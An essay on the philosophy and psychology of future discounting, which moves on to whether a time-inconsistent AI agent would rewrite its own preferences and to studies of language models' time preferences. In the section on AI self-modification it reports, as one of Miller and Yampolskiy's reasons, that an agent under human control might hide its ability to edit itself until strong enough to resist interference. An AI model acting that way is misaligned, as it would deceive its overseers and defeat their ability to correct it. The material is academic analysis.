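Gold compares the present self to a government that can repeal laws made by earlier governments, so the woman can work out a new plan for the whole person. But at ten she may deceive herself into thinking that her lasting view of Saturday mornings has changed, when she simply wants a drink, and she has no neutral point of view from which to check. She could reduce this risk by deciding in the afternoon what news would justify a third drink.

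## Is it irrational to care less about one's future self?

A drinker who stops after two glasses on Friday gives up some pleasure to feel well on Saturday. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked why anyone should do this. He pointed out that an egoist who asks why he should give up a pleasure for somebody else could equally ask why he should give one up for himself at a later date. If a person is only a series of experiences, it isn't obvious why he should care more about later parts of his own series than about someone else's. Sidgwick himself thought that next year's feelings should matter as much as the next minute's, if both were equally certain.

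People sometimes treat their later selves like strangers. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips, 2010) describes an experiment by Emily Pronin and colleagues (2008) in which people decided how much of an unpleasant liquid someone would drink for science. Some decided for themselves that day, some for themselves next semester, and others for the next participant. People assigned about as much to their future selves as others did to the next participant, but those deciding for themselves that day assigned less.

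### Connections that fade

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it need not be irrational to care less about one's distant future. He started from the psychological links between a person at two different times. She may remember an earlier experience, carry out an earlier intention, or still have the same beliefs, desires and character. Parfit called the extent of these direct links connectedness. Two selves are strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next.

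A woman of 70 may remember little of what she did at 20 and share few of the aims she had then. She is only weakly connected to her younger self, but an unbroken chain of strongly connected days joins them. Parfit called this chain continuity. He held that it makes her the same person, except in strange cases such as one person splitting into two. In an earlier paper, Parfit (1973) wrote that identity is all-or-nothing only "in its logic", while "in its nature it has degrees".

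Parfit thought that connectedness and continuity, not identity itself, give a person reason to care specially about her own future. Connectedness usually weakens with time, so one of her two reasons weakens too. He concluded that she can rationally care less about her more distant future, though she doesn't have to.

### Imprudence as a moral wrong

Parfit imagined a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. The boy hardly cares, because he doesn't identify with the man he will become. Parfit thought that if weak connectedness means we can't call the boy irrational, we should still call his choice morally wrong. It would be wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on another person, and the boy's future self resembles another person in the respects that matter here.

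This changes the objection to smoking without weakening it. According to *Summary of Discussion* (Dennett, 1982), Parfit held that adding to the total amount of suffering is open to moral criticism even if only the agent suffers. By that standard, pain in fifty years counts as much as pain today, so the boy must give his later self as much weight as prudence traditionally demanded. Dennett suggested instead that imprudence is wrong when it burdens society. Others in the discussion proposed that people have special duties to themselves, like those of a parent to a child.

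The boy's older self hasn't accepted the risks to his health, and by the time he exists it will be too late to refuse them. This is one reply to the objection that the boy is free to risk his own health. *How should we treat our future selves?* proposes a more limited duty of prudence, which requires a person to avoid choices that would leave her later self unable to live by whatever principles she then has. This duty would rule out a dangerous addiction, but probably not a late night.

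### What weak connections can excuse

Parfit's argument supports discounting for weak connectedness, not for delay itself. The woman who switches off her alarm at six and is annoyed at eight has hardly changed in two hours, so she can't say that the lost time belonged to someone else. To justify her discount on Parfit's grounds, the woman whose questionnaire answers valued $100 in a month at about $57 today would have to expect to lose 43 percent of her connections in that month.

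Connectedness can also fall suddenly. Suppose a student expects graduation to change her so much that she counts anything afterwards at half its value, but expects no other changes. She can have 16 the day before graduation or 30 the day after. She values the 30 at 15, so she prefers the 16, and she would make the same choice a year or an hour beforehand. She cares less about her later self but never reverses her preference. Someone whose connections all faded at the same constant rate wouldn't reverse her preference either, since she would discount exponentially.

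Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that gradual change is more troublesome because some connections fade faster than others. In one example, half of a woman's concern for her future depends on memories, of which she loses 50 percent a day, and half on character traits, of which she loses 20 percent a day. Her connectedness is 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.319 after three. She loses 32 percent of her remaining connectedness on the second day and 28 percent on the third, for the same reason that Sozou's average of survival curves flattens.

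Unlike Sozou's animal, though, Ahmed's woman doesn't become more patient over time, because she forms new memories every day, and they fade as fast as the old ones did. Each day she therefore starts again at the steep end of the discount curve, and her preferences can reverse.

Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument, which he considers the best justification for discounting, supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit. How serious this is depends on which psychological connections matter, and Parfit allowed that some might count more than others. If losing one's values is a reason to care less about one's future self, but forgetting yesterday's breakfast is not, the discount curve will be almost flat over days and weeks.

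Even a large psychological change may not be a good reason to care less about one's future self. Someone starting treatment for severe anxiety may hope to have very different fears and habits in a year. Her future self would then be less connected to her present self, but she could reasonably care a great deal about the person she hopes to become.

### Should every time count equally?

The philosopher David Brink (2011) defends equal concern by appealing to compensation. A woman who gives up a pleasure for a greater one later is compensated for her loss, but she isn't if she gives it up for a stranger. Parfit would answer that this argument assumes being the same person matters in itself, which he denies. Brink could appeal to continuity instead, since it lasts as long as the person does, but he would then need to explain why connectedness doesn't matter as well.

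Meghan Sullivan (2018) argues that rational preferences shouldn't depend on arbitrary differences, and that differences in timing are arbitrary. Parfit could accept this, because a change in character is more than a difference in timing. Her argument is stronger against people who prefer a reward only because it comes sooner. Some philosophers reply that arbitrary preferences can be harmless. For example, someone whose opera tickets are equally good this month or next may simply go this month. But she gives up nothing by going early, whereas someone who takes a reward of 16 today over one of 30 tomorrow gives up almost half.

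In another of Parfit's examples, a patient wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday, but equal concern for all parts of one's life implies that he should hope for the single hour. Sullivan accepts this conclusion. Anyone who rejects it but still considers a preference for the near future irrational has to explain why it matters whether pain is past but not how soon it will come.

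Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, doubts that anyone can separate a preference about time itself from everything that time brings. People age, their tastes change and they eventually die, and nearly everyone agrees that these can be reasons to discount. To isolate a pure preference for earlier rewards, we would have to imagine people unaffected by any of this, and Callender doubts that what is rational for them tells us much about ourselves. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful about calling people irrational on the basis of their discount curves. But the difficulty of identifying pure time preference does not show that it is reasonable.

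### Can a trader profit from someone who switches?

A separate objection is that others can exploit people whose preferences reverse. Suppose the man who discounts at 1/(1 + days) is due to receive 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a trader offers him 25 on Wednesday instead. He values the 16 at 8 and the 25 at about 8.3, so he agrees. On Tuesday the trader offers him 13 immediately to give up the 25. He now values the 25 at 12.5, so he agrees again. He ends up with 13 on Tuesday instead of 16, and the trader keeps the other 3.

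A sophisticated man would refuse the first trade because he would foresee that he was exchanging 16 on Tuesday for 13 on Tuesday. But foresight doesn't always protect people. In an example from Ahmed, Alice expects 60 units of wellbeing on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2. On Monday a trader offers her 30 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 of Wednesday's. On Tuesday the trader offers her 10 more units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 of Thursday's.

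| Trades accepted | Wednesday | Thursday | Total value on Monday | Total value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Monday's only | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Tuesday's only | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

If Alice is naive, she accepts both offers and loses 10 units on each day. If she is sophisticated, she knows on Monday that she will accept any offer the trader makes on Tuesday. Ahmed says that this foresight makes no difference, but that depends on whether the trader makes the second offer only to people who accepted the first. If he does, Alice can refuse on Monday and keep her 60 units on each day. If he will make it anyway, then on Monday she values the outcome of refusing at 86 and the outcome of accepting at 90, so she accepts both trades despite her foresight. On Monday she would give up as many as 22 of Wednesday's units for a device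 that blocked Tuesday's trade, so the trader could also make money by selling her one. A resolute chooser could instead plan to refuse on Tuesday.

Callender doubts that such examples prove anyone irrational. The trader has to know when Alice's preferences will change and what prices she will accept, and few of us meet traders like that. But some businesses resemble such traders. Ahmed mentions people who pay for annual gym memberships and then rarely go, though they may just have been too optimistic about how often they would exercise.

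Another reply is that Alice's loss may not be any one self's fault. On both Monday and Tuesday, she would rather have made neither trade than both. But on Monday she can't control what she will do on Tuesday, and by Tuesday she can't undo Monday's trade. If the second offer is certain to come, each self does the best it can. Two strangers could lose out to a middleman in the same way, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational.

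This defence is more persuasive when the selves really differ. Callender imagines someone who explains that he bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago. It would be odd to insist that he follow his old preference, since his tastes and circumstances may have changed for good reasons. Alice's preferences change overnight while almost everything else about her stays the same, so it is harder to excuse her by treating her as two people with different aims.

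Callender combines the threat of exploitation with the argument about arbitrariness to make what he considers the best case for exponential discounting. To avoid exploitation, a person has to be time-consistent. If dates are arbitrary, her preferences should also be time-invariant. Halevy showed that these two properties make her preferences stationary, and under some standard assumptions this means that she discounts exponentially. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender 2023) derives exponential discounting similarly from premises suggested by equal concern for different times. In his earlier article, however, Callender rejects the conclusion because people's lives and preferences change too much for either requirement to hold generally.

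Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that we should care equally about our present and future selves. Someone who discounts by half every week is time-consistent but gives almost no weight to next year. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, therefore thinks the debate about the shape of the discount curve misses the point. He agrees that non-exponential discounting can be rational if any discounting is, but he defends a discount rate of zero.

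### Do people who feel less connected discount more?

Parfit's argument concerns what is rational, but psychologists have tested whether people actually discount more when they feel less connected to their future selves. Shane Frederick (2003) found almost no relationship. People who expected to be very different in 20 years were about as patient over that period as people who expected to stay much the same.

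Bartels and Rips also found mostly weak correlations when they compared different people over the same delay. They then compared periods within each person's life. In their first study, 39 students rated how similar they would be to their present selves after 1 to 40 years, and stated what delayed payments were worth to them. They were less patient over periods in which they expected to change more, with a median correlation of −0.65. But expected change and impatience were both greatest in the early years, so anything else that levelled off over time could have produced the same pattern. In a follow-up with equal seven-year periods, the correlation was −0.34. When students directly compared their selves at the start and end of each period, it was only −0.11 and not statistically significant.

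To separate the effects of personal change and delay, Bartels and Rips asked students to choose payments for fictional characters who each had one life-changing experience, such as a religious conversion, after 10, 20 or 30 years. On a scale from 1 to 4, the students' patience averaged 2.86 over periods that included such an event and 3.18 over other periods. The difference supports Parfit's idea as a description of how people reason about others, though a conversion might also change how much someone wants money. They therefore ran another study with events chosen to have similar effects on the desire for money and the chance of receiving it, and still found a difference, though a smaller one (2.96 against 3.11).

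Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change how connected people felt to their future selves. Of 141 students about to graduate, some read that graduation radically changes a person's identity, and others read that identity stays stable. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one of them would win a certificate. Those who had read that identity changes wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

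These students might have been impatient because they didn't know what they would want in a year. In a second experiment, Bartels and Urminsky let some people wait to choose the shop until the certificate became usable. This made people more patient overall, but reading that their identity would change still made them less patient. In another experiment, some people considered whether they could think of two reasons why they would stay the same, and others considered whether they could think of ten. Ten seemed harder, which made that group feel less connected to their future selves, and they chose to buy a laptop 1.8 months earlier on average than the other group, although its price was falling.

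Bartels and Urminsky also asked 71 adults about delays of a month and a year. People who felt less connected to their future selves were less patient over a year, but their present bias didn't change significantly. The sample was too small to rule out an effect on present bias, but the result suggests that weak connectedness makes people less patient in general and doesn't explain why their preferences reverse.

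Hal Hershfield and his colleagues found in 2009 that people who felt more similar to their selves ten years in the future had more savings and other assets. Savings could be a cause of this feeling as well as an effect, since wealth may make the future seem more predictable. The researchers also found that people discounted future money less if their brain activity was similar when they thought about their present and future selves. In Hershfield's 2011 experiment, people who saw a digitally aged version of themselves in virtual reality said they would put $172 of an imaginary $1,000 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for those who saw their present selves. The image might have made old age easier to picture without making people feel more connected to their future selves. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) cite later studies that link a stronger feeling of continuity with one's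 future self to exercise and lower discounting.

Attempts to replicate related findings have been less successful. Bartels and Urminsky (2015), in *To Know and to Care*, reported that reminding people what else they could do with their money reduced spending more among those who felt connected to their future selves. Chandler and Kline Struhl (2026) found that reminders reduced spending, but connectedness didn't change the effect. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two preregistered replications that cast doubt on whether writing to one's future self reduces delinquent choices or risky investments. In the four studies in *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, short writing tasks also didn't reliably make people more concerned with the future. The spending and letter-writing studies didn't repeat the graduation experiment, so they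 cast more doubt on quick ways of making people feel connected than on the link between connectedness and patience.

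## Would an inconsistent artificial agent make itself consistent?

Writing a letter to one's future self seems to do little to change how people choose. An artificial agent might have a more direct method, because it may be able to edit the program that contains its preferences. If it discounts hyperbolically and foresees that its later selves will undo its plans, it seems to have a good reason to change how it weighs future rewards.

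Miller and Yampolskiy think many advanced AI systems would start out inconsistent. A system might take its preferences from people, who are often inconsistent. Or its preferences might emerge unpredictably from its code, and most possible discount functions are inconsistent. The second argument is weak because developers won't necessarily produce the kind of function that is most common among the possible ones, and the usual choice in computer science is exponential discounting, which is consistent.

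### Why preserving a goal can mean changing it

An artificial agent could have the same discount function as the man choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it would value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, but predict that on Tuesday it will take the 16. Preventing this would be worth 2 to it. The man would need a device to put the 16 out of reach, and probably another for the next temptation, whereas the agent could edit itself once to cover every later choice.

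This seems to conflict with a well-known argument in AI safety. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which define what they are trying to achieve. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that could foresee such a change would try to prevent it, because the change would be a disaster by the agent's present standards.

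Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score. They prove that an agent will refuse such an edit if it correctly predicts how the edited version would behave and judges the result by its current utility function. Such a chess program would refuse because it would win fewer games if it were satisfied with everything. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a similar proof that an agent will not choose to change its temporal discount.

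But Everitt and colleagues' agents discount exponentially, so they keep their plans by keeping their discount formula. A hyperbolic discounter can't keep both. On Monday our agent cares 1.5 times as much about Tuesday as about Wednesday. On Tuesday it will care twice as much about Tuesday as about Wednesday if it leaves its formula alone. It has to change the formula to preserve Monday's priorities, so it has a reason to edit itself under Omohundro's reasoning.

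Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion through an exception that Omohundro allowed. An agent might benefit from changing its utility function if the change influenced other agents, for example by making itself intrinsically dislike giving in to blackmail. An inconsistent agent's later selves are in some sense other agents, so it might edit itself to influence them.

They add that the agent can't just accept its later self's choice, because if it found that choice acceptable, its utility function would already reflect that. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help predict what a real system would do. A system might also value leaving some decisions to its later selves, and its utility function would then have to include that value.

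### A hyperbola tied to one date

In Miller and Yampolskiy's version of the edit, the agent replaces its old weight of 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m),

where t is still the delay before the reward and m is the time since the edit. Suppose the agent makes this change on Monday. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 has a weight of 1/2 and is worth 8, while the 30 has a weight of 1/3 and is worth 10. These are Monday's values, so the agent waits.

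The edited agent is time-consistent, but it doesn't discount exponentially. On the day of the edit, waiting one more day for a reward halves its value. Nine days later, an extra day's wait reduces the value by an eleventh, and after a year by only about 0.3 percent. In the LessWrong forum post *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) had predicted this flattening for any hyperbolic discounter that could edit itself perfectly.

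After m days, the agent ranks rewards like an ordinary hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/(1 + m). k falls in the same way for a person who starts at k = 1 and learns about an unknown hazard by surviving it, so the two always make the same choice. But the person becomes more patient because the expected risk falls over time, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains. The edited agent has learned nothing about risk, and is patient only because its earlier self was patient when choosing between later days.

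The edit works because it attaches the weights to dates instead of delays, which is also why Strotz's birthday champagne upsets no plans. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) argues that inconsistency comes from measuring time from a moving present, not from the shape of the discount curve.

The outcome depends on when the agent edits itself. If it did so on Tuesday instead, m would be 0 that day and it would take the 16. The edit therefore favours whichever self makes it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that, for an inconsistent agent, there is no unambiguous sense in which one way of behaving is better than another. Monday's edit is an improvement only when judged by the agent's preferences on Monday.

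The agent also gives up time-invariance. Offered 16 immediately or 30 the next day, it takes the 16 if the offer comes on Monday and waits if it comes on Tuesday. Halevy's result makes this unavoidable, because the agent is time-consistent but its preferences are not stationary. Two agents that started with identical programs would make different choices if they had edited themselves a year apart.

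### Which changing weights are consistent?

Strotz's result, that only exponential discounting is consistent, assumes that every self applies the same weights to the same delays. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights change as the agent gets older. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the self at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

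d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

To be consistent, a later self has to keep the first self's weights, though it may multiply them all by the same number, since this changes no choices. On Monday, our agent's weights for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The edited agent still uses these on Tuesday. The unedited agent uses 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which are 2, 1.5 and 1.33 times as large, so it is inconsistent because these multiples differ.

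Time inconsistency can make an agent do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, or wait and collect 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step it waits, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step the 3/4 is only one step away, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would wait twice and collect the 3/4.

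Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead and so have this kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think such failures are rare in practice, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

If this agent edited itself at the first step, it would fix its weights at 1 for the first two steps and 0 for all later ones. This would make it consistent, but after collecting the 2/3 it would be permanently indifferent to everything that followed. It would not object to this at the first step, because at that point it doesn't care about anything after the second step.

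A sophisticated agent could avoid endless delay without an edit. Lattimore and Hutter treat its successive selves as players in a game, as Laibson did, and prove that the game has an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. This example has two equilibria, because the selves can expect to collect at either even-numbered or odd-numbered steps. If they expect even steps, the second self collects the 2/3, because it knows that the third self would wait and that any later reward is beyond its horizon. If they expect odd steps, the first self collects the 1/2.

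The first self prefers to wait for the 2/3, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it can choose this equilibrium because it moves first. But once it has waited, the second self is in the same position and could also treat itself as the first player and wait for the 3/4, which would bring back the endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter consider having to choose between equilibria another reason to use time-consistent discounting from the start.

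*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) defends equilibrium plans for agents that have no useful commitment device. The plan that other researchers call "globally optimal" is optimal only for the initial self, and later selves may abandon it. This is a good argument for an agent that can't edit itself, but an agent that can edit itself already has a commitment device.

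### Reasons to wait or do nothing

Some agents would gain little from making themselves consistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if successive selves' discount weights differ only slightly, the first self loses little from the later selves' choices. For example, rounding errors in an exponential discount function do little harm.

A naive agent would see no need for the edit, because it expects its later selves to carry out its plans. Everitt and colleagues describe a related agent, which they call ignorant. It doesn't realise that an edit will change its future behaviour, so it is indifferent between editing itself and not, and may damage itself by accident. The naive agent instead fails to foresee what will happen if it *doesn't* edit itself, though it might learn after breaking enough of its own plans.

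Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why even an agent that understands the problem might not edit itself, at least at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its creators locked its utility function to keep it aligned with human needs.

An inconsistent agent may also not want to make itself consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to someone who is attracted to very charitable people but dislikes coming second to the strangers they help. She could remove the dislike only by becoming a person who doesn't mind being neglected by someone she loves. Similarly, an agent may be able to resolve a conflict between its goals only by abandoning one of them.

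A third reason is that the agent may have an easier way to bind its successor, which is to leave it with less intelligence, fewer resources or poorer information. If the successor knows this, it may follow the old plan because it trusts its predecessor's judgement more than its own. This works only if the predecessor can foresee most of the situations its successor will face, and a less intelligent successor may also carry out the plan badly. For a capable agent in a complicated world, the edit looks like the better option.

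The fourth reason is that an agent under human control might hide its ability to edit itself until it was strong enough to resist interference. The fifth is that an agent might be so busy capturing resources in an expanding universe that it couldn't spare even a few nanoseconds for the edit. But an agent that waits gives up some control to its later selves, because each of them would want to tie the hyperbola to its own date. This loss of control is negligible over nanoseconds if the agent's preferences change over days, but it could be large over months of hiding, so a sophisticated agent would need a strong reason to wait that long.

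The last reason comes from relativity. The edited formula depends on how much time has passed, and clocks moving at different speeds measure different amounts of it. Suppose an edited agent sends a copy of itself on a very fast journey, and the copy returns after nine days by the original's clock but only one by its own. Another day's delay would reduce a reward's value by an eleventh for the original and by a third for the copy. This seems more like a complication than an obstacle, since the agent could specify in advance which clock to use.

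### What if the edit goes wrong?

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. Because such an agent discounts the future by a factor δ at each step, a change to itself that does great harm much later can look like a tiny mistake now. In the worst case, the loss after t steps is ε/δ^t, capped at everything the agent could have gained.

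Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 per step, with δ = 0.9, so its whole future is worth at most 10. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss reaches about 1 after 22 steps and the full 10 after 44, though some such agents would lose less. Tětek and colleagues also found that mistaken beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor don't make losses grow this way, as long as the agent chooses perfectly given those mistakes.

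The formula assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't apply directly to a hyperbolic discounter. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the same reasoning gives a possible loss of ε × (1 + t), which grows more slowly than it does under exponential discounting. In both cases, an agent has the least reason to be careful about an edit's most distant effects, even though the edit will govern its choices for as long as it exists.

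Two papers suggest that such mistakes might be hard to correct. *Layered Mutability* (2026) discusses agents that load a file describing themselves into every interaction and can edit that file. Such an agent may behave differently as soon as it changes the file, whereas people's descriptions of themselves affect their behaviour only weakly. If the agent later restores the old file, it may still have memories formed under the new one. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that edits which improve short-term performance can also weaken an agent's ability to learn from later correction.

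Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI system has reason to avoid making itself more capable until it knows how to align the improved version with its own goals. Otherwise it faces the same danger from its successor that people face from advanced AI. This argument supports caution about self-modification in general, but supports it less for changes to discount weights, which need not make the successor more powerful. Doing nothing isn't a safe default, because an inconsistent agent that leaves itself unchanged will still have a successor that disagrees with it.

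### Could the selves compromise?

The agent's selves might also compromise. Monday's self gives Tuesday 1.5 times the weight of Wednesday, and Tuesday's self gives Tuesday twice the weight. Suppose they agree on 1.75. The sooner reward of 16 then counts as 28, which is less than the later reward of 30, so the agent waits. If the sooner reward were 18, it would count as 31.5, so the agent would take it. In both cases, Monday's self would have waited and Tuesday's self would have taken the sooner reward.

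Monday's self has little reason to offer this compromise if it can edit the program alone, because after the edit Tuesday's self will have no wish to object. The bargaining Ainslie describes is therefore more useful to agents that can edit themselves only partly or not at all. abramdemski mentions that the present self could instead give in and adopt its later selves' preferences, as people do when they resolve to "live in the present". That would also make the agent consistent, but on Monday our agent would lose the 2 that it wanted to save.

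### When no self comes first

Monday's self has the advantage over Tuesday's because it comes first, but if preferences vary with context and the contexts keep recurring, no self naturally comes first.

The argument for editing applies only if the agent ranks the same outcomes differently in different contexts. An assistant that writes formally to lawyers and casually to friends has no conflict to fix, because it doesn't object in either context to what it does in the other.

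Suppose an agent alternates between contexts A and B. On each turn it can work on the current context's favourite project, which is worth 3 in that context and nothing in the other, or on a shared project that is worth 2.5 in both. Over two turns, the totals are:

| | Value judged in A | Value judged in B |
|---|---|---|
| Each context pursues its favourite | 3 | 3 |
| Both work on the shared project | 5 | 5 |
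| A makes its preferences permanent | 6 | 0 |
| B makes its preferences permanent | 0 | 6 |

The argument for editing still applies, and is more urgent because each context risks losing everything if the agent edits itself in the other one first. But the outcome depends on which context the agent is in when it discovers how to edit itself. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't determine which context's preferences should prevail. It requires all the selves to share the same weights, but the "first" self is just the one we start counting from. If the agent thinks ahead in only one context, that context's preferences will probably prevail, but as with Schelling's boy and his blanket, that doesn't make them better.

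If each context had an equal chance of editing first, each could expect only 3 on average, so both would do better by agreeing in advance to make the shared project permanent. Such agreements are harder if the contexts also discount at different rates. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, show that a group's combined preferences can be time-consistent if they can depend on the date. Suppose A discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day and B by 0.5. If they fix an equal mixture of the two on the first day, then by day 10 A's weight is 0.35 and B's is 0.001, so A, the more patient context, decides almost everything. If they instead reset the mixture to equal every day, the agent becomes inconsistent again.

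Recurring contexts can also cooperate without any edit because, unlike successive selves, they can retaliate. If A takes its favourite project instead of the shared one, it gains 0.5, but it loses 2.5 if B does the same on the next turn. This threat of retaliation works only while both contexts keep their own preferences. If A can edit the program, it gains another 1 over every two turns by making its preferences permanent, and B no longer has a reason to retaliate.

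## Do the time preferences of today's AI systems shift with context?

An agent can remove a conflict between its preferences in different contexts, by editing or bargaining, only if those preferences are definite. Researchers have looked for definite preferences in language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by asking the models to choose between hypothetical sums of money.

### Do their answers follow a discount curve?

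In early tests from February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after 1 to 60 months. Its choices fitted a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbola also fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models', though this comparison left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found less consistent time preferences in a group of mostly small models that anyone can download. They varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting, and most models showed no regular trade-off between the two. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even accepted less extra money for longer waits. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, which required more money for longer waits, as a person would.

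As with people, a good fit does not prove that preferences reverse. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test, which offers the same pair of rewards at near and distant dates. Asking both questions on the same day can mislead about people, because their circumstances may change before the distant date arrives, but it is less likely to mislead about a language model. If its developers leave it unchanged and it starts each conversation afresh, the model should answer "today or next week?" in much the same way whenever someone asks. It is therefore time-invariant, and by Halevy's result any failure of stationarity makes it time-inconsistent. But this argument assumes that the wording and setting of the question stay the same, and changing either can greatly affect the answer.

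### Patient and impatient answers from one model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models the 27-question Kirby questionnaire. Qwen3-4B had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day, and Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had 0.0016. The human control group in Kirby's original study had a rate of 0.013, so the models seemed five to eight times more patient.

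The researchers then raised the later reward until the model switched to it, stopping at 20 times the immediate one. On this test, Qwen3-4B had a median discount rate (k) of 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score. When it had to write out its reasoning first, it often chose the immediate reward even at the 20-fold limit. For example, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, saying the $31 gave "immediate access to the money". That choice implies a k above 2.7, more than 1,000 times its questionnaire score. When told to answer as a heroin user, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched when the later sum rose to $925, even though it gave nearly the same reason for taking the $47 both times.

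In another test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. A later version of Qwen3-4B nearly always picked whichever option came first. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always picked the $20,000. Leading models are therefore less erratic than small ones, at least when a question has a right answer.

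Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference inside the later version of Qwen3-4B. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers copied internal activity from one run of the model into another and checked whether its choice changed. This and other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. Adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. The preference was easiest to detect at layer 26, but changing the activity there had less effect. The same layers also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, which is unrelated to time preference. Finding where a choice takes shape in a model does not reveal a separate patient self, and the same is true of brain scans of people.

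Choices about risk show a milder instability. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that twelve models ranked investments fairly consistently, but that moving an option within the list or adding a clearly worse one could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Such a change affects the final choice only when two options are nearly equal, so it could explain a switch over one dollar but not a thousandfold difference in k. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still question whether such measured preferences are stable traits.

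### The effect of mentioning pressure

The most careful test of context so far is Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). They gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered it 30 times in each condition. They shuffled the questions, varied which option came first, and multiplied the sums of money by 1.3 in half of the runs in case the models had memorised the originals.

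In the plain version, all seven models were patient, with median k between 0.0003 and 0.006. In a second condition, the model read that it had failed repeatedly and that others had criticised it. In a third, it was told in a fresh conversation to imagine being under pressure. In the last, it answered the plain questionnaire first and then got the same sentence about pressure as a follow-up. The last column below shows how the average changes would affect a model that starts with a k of 0.002.

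| Condition | Change in k | What $100 in 30 days is worth now |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questionnaire | – | $94 |
| Story of failure and criticism | 1.4 times | $92 |
| Pressure, in a fresh conversation | 2.8 times | $86 |
| Pressure, after a first set of answers | 12.6 times | $57 |

The effect of the failure story disappeared when Ozer and Nti excluded runs in which a model gave the same letter for every question. The effect of pressure in a fresh conversation came mainly from four models (Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus), while GPT-5.6, Kimi and Claude Sonnet showed no shift. The follow-up had a much broader effect. The second set of answers was more impatient than the first in 87 percent of 209 conversations and more patient in only 1.4 percent.

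If pressure weakened a model's self-control, the same sentence should have had a similar effect wherever it appeared. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models mostly took being asked the same questions again as a cue to give different answers. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to give the answers a user seems to want.

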